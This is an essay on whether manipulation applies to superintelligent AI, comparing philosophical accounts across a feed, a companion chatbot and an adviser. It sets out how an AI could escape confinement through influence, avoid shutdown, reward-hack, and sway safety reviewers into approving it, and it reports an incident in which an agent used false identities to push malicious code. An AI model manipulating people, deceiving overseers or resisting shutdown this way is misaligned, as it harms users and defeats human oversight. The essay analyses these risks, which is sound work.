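# Manipulation by superintelligent AI: whether the concept fits and why it matters

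## Background: manipulation, online platforms and superintelligence

Manipulation is influence on what a person believes, feels or chooses that is neither force nor honest persuasion. The word can be neutral, as when a pilot manipulates the controls of an aircraft, but saying that one person manipulates another is nearly always an accusation. Until recently, philosophers seldom studied manipulation for its own sake. They discussed it in medical ethics, where a patient's consent to an operation is in doubt if the surgeon obtained it by manipulation, and in arguments about advertising. Interest grew once online services had detailed records of their users and software that adapts to each of them, and it grew again with AI systems that hold conversations.

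A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks, including social skill. Such a system might influence millions of people at once, adapting its approach to each person. The concept of manipulation developed around human examples such as guilt trips and sales tactics, and it isn't obvious that it still applies to such a system. This matters because people use the word to decide what to resent, forbid and build.

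### Persuasion, coercion, deception, manipulation

Suppose Ana wants her partner Ben to clean the house. She can tell him that crumbs are attracting mice to the kitchen. This is rational persuasion, which *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes as influence by reasons that the other person can think about and evaluate. Ben may find her reason weak and decide not to clean.

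If a woman tells a man that she will change the locks unless the kitchen is clean by six, she is using coercion. Kiener's *Coercion* defines this as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Physical coercion moves or confines the body. Volitional coercion, as Kiener calls the other type, arranges a person's situation so that he must act in a certain way to avoid harm. The standard example is the robber's "Your money or your life". A threat, unlike an offer, proposes to make someone worse off for refusing. Susser and colleagues point out that coercion and persuasion, though morally close to opposites, are both open, in that the target usually knows that someone is trying to influence him, and how.

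Deception is less open. In an example from Susser and colleagues, one partner gets the other to clean by falsely saying that their mother is coming to visit. Cleaning is a perfectly rational response to that false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the dictionary definition of lying as making a false statement with the intention to deceive, but adds that no definition is generally accepted. People can also mislead without stating anything, as when Iago, in *Othello*, leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation, and it is one on the broad definition given above.

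Now suppose that Ana says nothing false. She sulks through dinner, sighs at the sink, and truthfully mentions that her sister's husband never needs asking. Ben cleans the kitchen, feeling guiltier than a dirty kitchen warrants. Ana made no threat like the robber's, but few people would say that she gave Ben reasons and let him weigh them. She manipulated him. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, observed that a large portion of the wrongs people do to friends and loved ones are of this type, and that people who would never steal from or assault each other often manipulate each other.

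Manipulation takes many forms. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised in March 2026, gives the example of Irving, who has failed to convince Tonya by argument and turns to other means. He might nag her, warn her that her friends will scorn her (peer pressure), make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his (gaslighting), or make her feel bad about herself and then present his preferred option as the remedy. Some of these tactics, though not nagging, depend on her not noticing what he is doing.

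The boundaries of manipulation are unclear on both sides. On the side of coercion, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 book on informed consent. A doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient, intimidated but unconvinced, takes it. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation, but some writers would apply the word coercion to cases that seem even milder. Kiener cites an experiment in El Paso in which researchers put mirrors inside shopping carts to make shoppers more aware of their weight while they bought food, and an argument that the shame this causes in some shoppers could be coercive.

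Some influences that are close to persuasion supply no new reason and still seem harmless. A graphic picture of a smoker's lungs may give a smoker no new information, and a clean shirt at a job interview is poor evidence of what its wearer is like on other days. Few people would call either manipulative. So describing manipulation as "neither force nor honest persuasion" doesn't settle which influences count as manipulative. Philosophers have proposed rival accounts of what else is required, including hiddenness, trickery and pressure.

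Whether an influence is manipulative is also a separate question from whether it is wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an interrogator named Irving plays on the feelings of Tonya, a captured terrorist, to find a bomb she has hidden. He manipulates her, but most people would think he was justified. The usual view is that manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the case against it, as the bomb does here. Some philosophers disagree. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the encyclopedia discusses, counts much everyday tact as manipulation, such as soothing an insecure guest so that the evening goes well, and concludes that manipulation is not typically bad.

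### How a platform selects what people see

A platform is an online service, such as a video site or a social network, whose algorithms select what each user sees. Roughly speaking, when someone opens the app, the software gathers a set of candidate items. For each item, a statistical model trained on records of past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to click and how long she will watch if she does. A formula turns these estimates into a score, and the items with the highest scores go to the top of the screen. The software then records what she does, and the next round of training uses those records to adjust the model.

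Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user has a 20 per cent chance of clicking on one video and would watch it for 30 seconds if she did, and a 5 per cent chance of clicking on another, which she would watch for 200 seconds. The expected viewing times are 0.20 × 30 = 6 seconds and 0.05 × 200 = 10 seconds, so a system that ranks by expected watch time puts the second video first. The calculation doesn't include why she would keep watching, so a video that delights her and one that fills her with dread rank equally if their expected viewing times are the same.

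*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post on the philosophy of algorithms, illustrates that gap with a made-up case. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. It measures interest in a video by how long a user stays on it before scrolling on, and interest in an advertisement by its click rate. After some training, the algorithm shows Americans of all political views extreme right-wing videos that urge insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, while others find them repulsive and can't look away. Both groups watch and click at high rates, so the algorithm is doing well by its own measures.

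If a person had picked those videos to hold frightened viewers, we would readily say that he manipulated them. But the engineer in the story expected to show people things they already cared about, and had no idea that this would happen. The algorithm doesn't seem to have intentions, and most philosophers who write about manipulation think that it requires an intention, conscious or not. So either nobody manipulated the viewers, however it felt to them, or manipulation can happen without anyone intending it. The post takes the second view, as does the paper it draws on, "Manipulative Machines" by Jessica Pepp and colleagues, a chapter in the collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022).

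Much of the public alarm came from a simpler worry, that people were deliberately using platforms to steer others. Susser and colleagues trace it to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In 2016 the firm claimed to tailor political advertisements to individual voters' personality traits, which it inferred from online quizzes and social media use. The following year an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenage users felt "worthless" or "insecure"; Facebook said it had never used the information to target advertisements. Both stories concern what companies said they could do, and neither is evidence that any voter or teenager acted differently as a result. They do show why Susser and colleagues thought the medium itself mattered. Unlike a billboard, which is the same for every driver, a website can adjust to each visitor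 as she uses it and keep learning from what she does.

Someone might defend the platforms by saying that a screen has to show something first, so some influence is unavoidable. Philosophers had already debated this argument over "nudges", the small changes to a setting that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend for steering people towards better choices. For example, a cafeteria manager must put some dish at eye level, so it may as well be the salad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of Jones, who is bound to bump into other passengers on a crowded subway car, but is not therefore entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it depends on Jones having done it deliberately. An algorithm that ends up influencing people in harmful ways because doing so raised its score is a harder case,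 which the subway example does not address.

### Superintelligence

The algorithms behind today's feeds have one narrow skill, predicting responses. They don't argue, and they can't explain a choice to the person it affects. A superintelligence would be able to predict responses, converse fluently, plan far ahead and understand human motives better than the best negotiator or therapist. The definition's clause about social skill matters because a machine that surpassed people in mathematics alone might be dangerous in other ways, but would have no special talent for influencing anyone.

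No system in use in October 2026 meets the definition. Current systems outdo most specialists on some well-specified problems, especially in mathematics and programming, but still need people to direct and check their longer and more open-ended work. How far they are from superintelligence is disputed. Forecasts for systems that match human professionals range from a few years to several decades, and some researchers doubt that present methods will get there at all. The forecasts vary partly because forecasters have different milestones in mind. Doing most office work well is a much lower bar than far exceeding the best humans at nearly everything. The timing affects how urgently anyone needs to settle what the concept of manipulation covers, but it has little bearing on the answer.

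### The feed, the companion and the adviser

The discussion uses three concrete cases. The first, called "the feed", is a recommendation algorithm of the kind just described, which ranks videos by each user's predicted watch time. It writes nothing and works only by choosing among videos that other people made.

The companion is a chatbot built for friendship. It remembers the user's birthday and asks about her day, and the company behind it earns more the longer she talks. Suppose that when she says goodnight, it replies that it will miss her, and then asks about her sister. A friend who did this might be showing affection or using a mild form of the emotional blackmail on Irving's list. It is hard to say which the companion is doing, or whether the distinction makes sense for a chatbot. If training rewarded long conversations, it may reply this way simply because similar replies kept earlier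 users from leaving. Unlike the feed, though, the companion uses attention, warmth and hints of disappointment, as human manipulators do.

A superintelligent adviser that answers questions using only true statements might still be able to steer people's decisions, although it can look very safe. If a patient asks it whether to have an operation, it can tell him that 90 per cent of patients survive or that 10 per cent die. These are the same fact, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions some evidence that patients are more likely to choose surgery when they hear the survival figure. A surgeon who exploits this difference is relying on a rough tendency in people generally. The adviser might be able to predict how this particular patient would respond to each of a thousand accurate answers, and choose the one that leads him to the decision it wants, or to the decision its training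 has made it tend to steer people towards. He would hear no falsehood and feel no pressure, and he might even get more good reasons than a human doctor would have had time to give.

The feed most sharply raises the question of whether the word "manipulation" applies to machines or only to the people who make and use them. The adviser raises the question of which influences count as manipulation when the influencer is far more capable than its target. If the adviser can foresee how every answer it could give would affect the listener, there is a risk that all of its answers count as manipulation, or that none do, and either way the word would no longer distinguish some influences from others. A third, practical question is whether the concept can guide how worried people should be, what the law should prohibit and what designers should try to keep out of their systems.

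These questions can be answered separately. A legislator might conclude that software never manipulates, strictly speaking, and still want to forbid what the companion does at bedtime. Anne Barnhill, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, has argued that for many purposes in applied ethics, a shared definition matters less than finding the feature of an influence that made someone complain and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. In the companion's case, one obvious candidate is that its warmth may be there because it keeps people talking. The corresponding feature is much less clear in the adviser's case, where every sentence is true and may well be useful.

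## The argument that a superintelligence could get its way by influencing people

The chapter "Manipulative Machines", by Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, opens with a machine that is allowed only to answer questions. Such a machine still affects the world, because people act on its answers. If an engineer designing a bridge asks how thick a beam should be and follows the advice, the machine has helped to shape the bridge.

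A system confined to conversation could do harm only if somebody helped it, so confinement can look like a safety measure. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers considered a stricter version, in which designers seal the system inside a simulated world. He pointed out that a perfect seal would be pointless, because a system is useful to us only if it affects us in some way, and even watching it lets information out. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) adds that the people outside decide what to do with the system's answers and whether to give it more freedom, so a system good enough at influencing them might not need any other way out. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) likewise lists persuasion and manipulation among the abilities that confer significant power at an advanced level, along with scientific research, engineering and political strategy.

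The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The system has a channel to people, who see what it produces and sometimes act on it.
2. The system has aims that human cooperation would serve.
3. The system can predict how people will respond to what it produces.
4. Influence can lead people to act against their interests or their better judgement.
5. So the system could obtain through people what it can't do by itself.

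The conclusion is only that the system could get its way by influencing people, and showing that it would takes a further step. Experiments on persuasion are the way to test the premise about prediction. We will assume for now that a superintelligence would satisfy that premise, and consider the other premises.

### The channel

Designers could narrow the channel through which a machine communicates with people, for example by restricting it to writing mathematical proofs and having a simple program check each proof before anyone relied on it. That machine would have little room to influence anyone, but it would be no use to a patient deciding about an operation. A superintelligent adviser would be valuable largely because it could answer questions that people can't answer themselves, and they often can't check those answers either.

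So there is pressure to give AI systems more room to influence people. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that people might voluntarily hand significant power to capable systems because the systems do useful work, as when a military gives one control of its drones. An AI companion couldn't do its job without hours of open-ended conversation. The premise that a system can influence people is therefore true of most systems that anyone would pay for, though designers have some control over how much influence is possible.

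### Whether a question-answerer has aims

A superintelligence might answer questions without aiming at anything, as a pocket calculator does. Eric Drexler, whose 2019 work Bales and colleagues discuss, argues that building advanced AI systems with no goals in the relevant sense is both possible and desirable. Such a system would work out its answer and print it, and nothing in the process would depend on what the reader did next.

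Carlsmith thinks systems with goals are likely anyway. Goals help a system carry out complex tasks, so designers may build them in. Training that rewards a system for doing complex tasks well may also lead it to pursue goals, even if nobody planned this. The systems that concern him use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand what gaining power would let them do. Having a goal in his sense doesn't require a conscious wish. Whether such planning amounts to an intention, and whether manipulation requires one, are separate questions.

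An AI that answers questions can have an incentive to influence people even if its only aim is accuracy. Suppose that its trainers reward it whenever a published forecast comes true, and someone asks whether a certain bank will fail this month. With invented numbers, if the AI answers no, the bank has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, so the answer has a 90 per cent chance of being right. If it answers yes, frightened customers withdraw their money and the bank has a 97 per cent chance of failing. An AI that chooses the answer more likely to come true will say yes and ruin a bank that would probably have survived, even though nobody gave it an aim concerning banks. The trainers could remove this particular incentive by scoring the AI only on events that its answers could not affect.

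Training can also give a system an aim that its trainers didn't intend. Bales and colleagues describe a system for playing a boat-racing game that was rewarded for scoring points and learned to steer in circles that kept earning points instead of winning the race. Another system learned to collect shields for protection from monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. These are small systems playing games, so they show how aims can go wrong but not how badly an adviser's would. They suggest, though, that telling a system to "just answer the question" doesn't guarantee that it has learned to aim at that.

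### Reasons to influence people

Many aims might give a system a reason to influence people. In an example from Bales and colleagues, a system that aimed only to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. It would presumably also do better if people gave it computing time and didn't switch it off. The idea that certain means are useful for a very wide range of ends is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom stated it in 2012 and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those means.

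Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may see that power would be useful and still not seek it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent that does pursue money or power may want only a moderate amount. To support the fear that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity, he argues, one must show that a wide range of them would probably seek power to that extreme degree, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful.

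Some researchers have tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence mathematically, and Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They showed that in certain simplified environments, an agent does best by keeping its options open under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in any of three other states. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. An agent that cares mostly about the long run therefore avoids shutdown in the other 18. If the people nearby control the off switch, the agent would seem to have a reason to influence them.

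But the result depends on how we count the states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with a sealed-off "Dreamland" of many harmless states, such as counting sheep. If the toy version had 97 of these, the highest reward would fall in Dreamland in 97 per cent of the possible orderings of the rewards. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there and stay. If that reasoning holds, we have an easy way to make AI systems safe. But if it fails because any sophisticated agent would regard the sheep-counting states as much the same as being off, then we learned little about shutdown from the original count either.

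He also doubts that counting possible rewards is good evidence about the agents that people will actually train. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. One can write down values that reverse this preference, and many more that favour blackmail or murder, but it doesn't follow that he came close to having them. Training might similarly make some values much more likely than others.

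Bales and colleagues had already accepted part of this before Thorstad's paper. They think the case for power-seeking would be stronger if its proponents looked more closely at the goals that future systems are likely to have. They are less persuaded by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon's suggestion that a highly intelligent system would reflect on its goals and seek ethical coherence. People have threatened large parts of humanity without any such change of heart, and Bales and colleagues see no reason to expect better of AI. A defender of Carlsmith could add that his argument needs only some of the systems in use to seek power in harmful ways, so it could succeed even if most had decent values. Thorstad could fairly ask for evidence that any of them would seek power in those ways.

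Part of Thorstad's evidence is a conversation with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that language models understand enough about human values to avoid the crudest misreadings of their instructions.

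An incident from July 2026 makes that sort of reassurance look weaker. *Incident Report*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test in which an AI agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, and AISI concluded that it was trying to complete its assigned task. The test conditions were unusual. The agents had open internet access, AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in only 10 of the 122 runs, and AISI couldn't tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

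Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then studied Mythos 5, the Anthropic model responsible, in simulated versions of the test. It frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. So a good answer to a moral question, like the one Thorstad got, is weak evidence about what a model will do during a task. None of this behaviour comes close to a bid for world domination, and Thorstad's demand for an argument that reaches that far still stands.

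The argument about influence doesn't require the system to have very bad values. Most people never rob a bank, but nearly everyone tries to influence others every day, and people too scrupulous to commit robbery can still present a plan they favour in a flattering light. A system with fairly decent values might do the same, and if it were much better at it than we are, it could often get its way. That much influence over a hospital or a ministry would be worrying even if the system never sought more. Whether many small influences could add up to a loss of collective power is a separate question about whole societies.

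The worry doesn't always depend on instrumental convergence. Bales and colleagues mention that people might deliberately give AI systems the goal of seeking power. People already commonly give AI systems goals that involve influence. For the feed and the companion, keeping people watching or talking is close to being the assigned task.

### How far influence reaches

People clearly do sometimes act against their interests or better judgement because of someone else's influence. Someone might clean a kitchen, for example, because he was made to feel guiltier than the mess warranted. But the argument needs the more specific claim that a superintelligence could influence the right people, on a matter they may care about a great deal, and far enough to get what it wants. Getting someone to hand over the keys to a laboratory is harder than getting her to watch another video.

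Some people will refuse whatever anyone says to them, and institutions can be set up to take advantage of this. If a decision requires two people who don't consult each other, and a system has a 30 per cent chance of persuading each, its chance of persuading both is 9 per cent, provided the two chances are independent. They won't be if the same message works on both people. In the July incident, human review and ordinary security practice stopped the worst outcomes, but AISI reported that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody being vigilant. A superintelligence would presumably find more of the gaps in these safeguards, but that doesn't mean it could find something to say that would persuade any given person.

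However, a system might not need anyone to act against their better judgement. It could offer honest advice so good that people gave it more and more to do. It could earn money and pay fair wages to workers who had no idea what they were helping to build. The conclusion that it could get its way through people would still hold, because that requires only effective influence, whether or not the influence is manipulative.

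### What calling it manipulation adds

Calling this influence "manipulation" might also imply that the system, or the company behind it, wronged the people it influenced. Suppose the adviser plays on a patient's fear of dying to get him to accept an operation he needs. He recovers, but he may still resent how the adviser treated him. The argument that a superintelligence could get its way doesn't cover this complaint, because the argument would apply equally to a system that simply paid people.

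Calling influence manipulation can also cast doubt on consent. If a hospital's managers give the adviser control of drug purchases because it showed them good evidence that this would save money, they are responsible for that decision. If the adviser got their signatures by exploiting a rivalry between two of them, the hospital has grounds for saying that its agreement doesn't count. But not all manipulation cancels consent. When a man buys a car after some flattery from the salesman, the sale is normally still valid. How much pressure or trickery it takes to cancel consent is unclear and probably depends on what is at stake.

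For safety, the most important addition is that a system's influence over people could weaken the evidence that it is safe. People often judge safety by asking reviewers who have studied the system and talked to it. Suppose that half of the systems a board reviews are safe, and that it approves 90 per cent of the safe ones and 20 per cent of the unsafe ones. An approved system then has a 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 82 per cent chance of being safe. If the unsafe systems could influence the board well enough to win approval 90 per cent of the time too, that chance would fall to 50 per cent, the same as before the review, though the reviewers might be just as confident.

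Honest persuasion doesn't have this effect to the same degree, because a safe system will usually have better reasons to offer and a careful board will notice. Designers therefore have a practical reason to care about the difference between persuasion and manipulation, even if they have no view on whether a machine can wrong anyone. Ordinary hazards don't raise this problem. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, as Carlsmith observes, but it doesn't try to stay in place or reassure inspectors. An AI system might deliberately reassure the people inspecting it. It might also do so without a plan, if its training had favoured answers that earlier reviewers liked.

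## What makes an influence manipulative

Suppose Ana manipulates Ben by sulking until he cleans the kitchen. Philosophers have proposed at least five accounts of what a manipulator does: bypass the other person's reason, trick them into a faulty state of mind, pressure them, influence them without their noticing, or use a method without caring whether it shows them any reasons. For now, we assume that a machine could have any intention manipulation requires, and look only at the influence.

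### Bypassing reason

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) suggests that the dominant view, if there is one, is that a manipulator deliberately bypasses or undermines the other person's ability to reason. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019) quotes a version by Allen Wood, who thinks manipulation bypasses or subverts rational decision-making and disrupts ways of choosing that people would endorse if they considered the matter clearly and without error.

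Subliminal advertising, as most people imagine it, clearly fits this view. A message urging people to drink Coke goes by too quickly for them to notice, and they buy some without thinking about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such advertising probably doesn't work nearly that well, but if it did, few people would hesitate to call it manipulative.

Ordinary manipulation rarely bypasses reason so completely. Ben does think about whether to clean the kitchen, and he takes his guilt into account. Counting every non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation would include too much. Asking a child how he would like it if someone took his toy appeals to feeling as well as fact, and it would be odd to call every use of the Golden Rule manipulative. It seems right to say instead that fitting emotions are part of reasoning well, so only unfitting ones bypass reason.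 But the definition then depends on the difference between fair and unfair appeals to emotion, which is most of what we wanted it to explain. Wood's point about endorsement helps a little, since a smoker might well endorse being moved by a picture of diseased lungs, while Ben probably wouldn't endorse being moved by a sulk.

Gorin objects that people can manipulate each other using only good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells one of his examples, in which James will inherit a fortune if Jacques dies. James knows that Jacques believes in God and thinks that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on. So James gives him arguments against God's existence that James considers sound. Jacques follows the arguments, accepts the conclusion and kills himself, as James had hoped. James's plan depended on Jacques using his reason and at no point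 bypassed it.

"Manipulation" seems a natural word for what James does, because he uses Jacques's own reasoning to bring about a result that Jacques doesn't know James wants. One could reply that James is wicked but not manipulative, since only his aim is wrong. Wood's endorsement clause doesn't obviously help to classify the case as manipulation, because Jacques would presumably endorse following good arguments where they lead.

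### Trickery

Noggle, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to get that person to fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if too much of it goes to something that hardly matters to the choice. On this account, deception is the kind of manipulation that aims at a false belief.

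This account explains very well why Iago is manipulative. He gives Othello a false belief about Desdemona, then a jealous rage that would be excessive even if the belief were true. The account also explains why Ana is manipulative, since Ben's guilt is out of proportion. It also distinguishes acceptable emotional appeals from manipulative ones. For example, frightening a smoker about cancer is fine if he ends up about as frightened as he should be.

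Defenders of the account disagree about whose ideals count. For Noggle, it depends on whether the influencer regards the state of mind as faulty. Suppose a preacher terrifies a child with descriptions of hell because he sincerely thinks terror is the right response. On Noggle's version, he isn't manipulating her. If the test is instead whether terror is in fact appropriate, he may be manipulating her even though he is sincere. Anne Barnhill adds that the target must fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically not in her self-interest, or probably not in the case at hand. She also suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose standards apply. This matters for AI because a system might have strange standards for human emotions, or none.

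Susser and colleagues object with two examples. In the first, you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends, who don't want to drink alone, parade excellent martinis in front of you. They have given you a desire that falls short of the ideal, but Susser and colleagues say your friends only tempted you, because you can see exactly what they are doing. In the second, different friends know that you worry about your weight. Before an evening when you plan to drink, they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You stay sober, which you agree is better. Although your state of mind has improved, Susser and colleagues think these friends manipulated you, because they secretly steered your decision.

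Some people would call the posts tactful help, so the second example isn't decisive. More seriously, much familiar manipulation doesn't seem to involve trickery. When teenagers push a friend to smoke, for example, he may correctly believe that they will scorn him if he refuses, and it is reasonable for him to dislike being scorned.

### Pressure

The smoking case suggests a different account, on which manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. The manipulator makes refusal unpleasant but leaves the target a real choice. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, draw the upper boundary at incentives so strong that no rational person could reasonably be expected to resist them. A teenager who nags her parents for a new phone applies much less pressure than that. She hides nothing and need not say anything false, and her parents give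 in because they want some peace.

Manipulation does not always involve pressure. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello without pressuring him, so most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate.

Even this weaker claim is doubtful. A customer who says she will shop elsewhere unless a store matches a lower price applies pressure, but she doesn't manipulate anyone.

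Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator directs it at a supposed weakness that will make the target unable to resist. This excludes the bargaining customer but still includes the nagging teenager, if she thinks her parents can't stand the noise. In Rudinow's final definition, people manipulate by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This covers more cases than trickery or pressure alone, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for both.

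### Hidden influence

The main claim of *Online Manipulation* is that manipulation is hidden influence. For Susser and colleagues, influence on someone's decision-making is hidden if she isn't aware of it, or if it undermines the assumptions she would normally rely on to notice it. The influencer must also intend it to be hidden. The definition in their shorter paper from the same year also includes targeting and exploiting weaknesses, but *Online Manipulation* treats these only as means and hiddenness as the one strictly necessary feature.

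It can be hard to say what has to be hidden. Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts disturbing pictures on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues think not, because an ordinary smoker can guess roughly why the pictures are there. But suppose the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce them, hoping people would give up smoking and drink more. The pictures would be the same, but smokers who found out would rightly feel manipulated. As the example shows, the account is most attractive because it fits how people often feel when they discover they have been manipulated. They feel that someone played them, and that they didn't understand their own reasons for acting.

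The obvious difficulty is manipulation that happens in the open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), borrows a case from Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he says things like "your mother and I will be sick with fear", until she feels so guilty that she cancels. She may know exactly what he is doing. In Klenk's own case, a marketing expert nearing thirty starts to see advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

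Susser and colleagues reply that if Janice can't resist the guilt, her father has coerced her, and if she can resist but gives in, she has acted on bad reasons. Either way, they say, he hasn't manipulated her. This seems hasty, because getting people to act on bad reasons is a large part of what manipulators do, and it would be strange if her father's influence stopped being manipulative just because she noticed it. They also assume that once we know about an influence, we can weigh it like any other consideration. Sometimes we can, but whether a person who knows about a targeted advertisement can reliably discount it is an empirical question that neither side can settle with invented examples.

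Klenk also objects that on this account, a car salesman who tries to exploit a buyer's pride hasn't manipulated him if the buyer sees through it. Whether manipulation occurs would then depend partly on how alert the victim is, which could encourage governments to educate the public when they should be restraining companies. This objection is less convincing because, as Susser and colleagues point out, deception works the same way. A lie that nobody believes deceives nobody, but we don't usually conclude that people who believe lies are at fault. Susser and colleagues also speak of "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, so a regulator could object to a practice without proving that it had worked on anyone.

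### Carelessness

Suppose a meditation app sends its users a reminder every afternoon. The company might have chosen the reminder because it helps people see that they have a reason to take a break. Or it might have chosen it because reminders increase use of the app, and would have sent it whether or not it showed anyone a reason. For Klenk, the company is manipulating its users only in the second case, though the message may be the same in both.

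More exactly, Klenk says that someone acts manipulatively if she aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons he may have to do so. She may still care a great deal whether he has such reasons. A car salesman can sincerely believe that you need the car and still manipulate you, if he would have used any pitch that worked. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaced the word "carelessness" with "indifference" because "carelessness" made people think of lazy manipulators, and many manipulators are careful schemers.

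This account covers both Iago and the nagging teenager, and explains what they have in common. It also corrects an oddity in the trickery account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* criticises for treating norm violation as the manipulator's aim when it is only a side effect. Ana, for example, wants a clean kitchen. She doesn't especially want Ben's guilt to be excessive, and would be just as happy if an appropriate amount were enough.

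Well-meant emotional appeals are the hardest cases for Klenk. A version of Mike might think Janice hasn't understood how much her parents will suffer, and make her feel guilty so that she will. If he keeps at it all weekend, many people will still say he is manipulating her, but on Klenk's account he isn't, because he cares about showing her a reason. The account also counts some people as manipulators who don't seem to be. Someone who plays cheerful music to lift a grieving friend's mood probably doesn't ask whether it reveals a reason to feel better.

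Klenk accepts that his definition is broad. It counts many parents of small children, well-meaning designers of nudges and many sellers as manipulators, and it may even make coercion a type of manipulation. He uses the word neutrally and suspects that manipulation in his sense is often permissible. His position is consistent, but if comforting a friend is manipulation, then learning that an AI system manipulates its users gives us little reason to object until someone explains what is wrong with the particular way it does so.

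### The three cases

We can compare the accounts using three hypothetical cases. The feed shows a user frightening videos that she can't look away from. The companion tells her that it will miss her. The adviser gives a patient the true answer that it predicts will lead him to accept an operation.

| Account | The feed | The companion | The adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Yes. Dread holds her attention whether or not she thinks the video is worth watching. | Probably. She stays to avoid disappointing it, without having been given a good reason to stay. | Unclear. He weighs good reasons, but the wording may tip the balance. |
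| Trickery | Yes. The videos get more fear and attention than they merit. | Yes, if nothing in the chatbot misses her, since her guilt is then misplaced. | No, unless the true statements add up to a false picture or excessive fear. |
| Pressure | No. Nobody makes her pay for closing the app. | Yes, mildly. Leaving means letting down something she treats as a friend. | No. It attaches no cost to refusing. |
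| Hidden influence | Yes, unless she understands why she is seeing these videos. | Yes, if she takes the warmth for affection. | Yes, if he doesn't know that it chose its answer for the effect on him. |
| Carelessness | Yes. The ranking would be the same if the videos gave her no reason to watch. | Yes. Replies that kept people talking scored well whatever reasons they gave. | It depends. No, if it chose the answer to show him his reasons; yes, if any effective answer would have done. |

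The feed is manipulative on four of the five accounts, and the companion probably is on all five. The accounts give different verdicts on the adviser because they use different criteria. Trickery, pressure and, for the most part, the bypassing of reason depend on what reaches the patient. If the statements are true, the reasons good and the tone calm, these accounts give little ground for objection. Hiddenness and carelessness also depend on how the adviser chose its answer. Two advisers could say exactly the same thing to the patient, one to inform him and the other to steer him, and only on these two accounts would the difference matter in itself. The friends who posted accurate articles about calories are a small human example of the same problem.

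With human manipulators, these features usually come together. Iago hides his aims, plants false beliefs, and would use anything else that worked. People who want to control others often need a lie or an exaggerated feeling, because good reasons seldom get someone to do exactly what another person wants. James could rely on arguments he thought were sound, but only because Jacques happened to hold an unusual pair of beliefs. A superintelligent adviser might find a similar opportunity with nearly anyone if it could predict people well enough.

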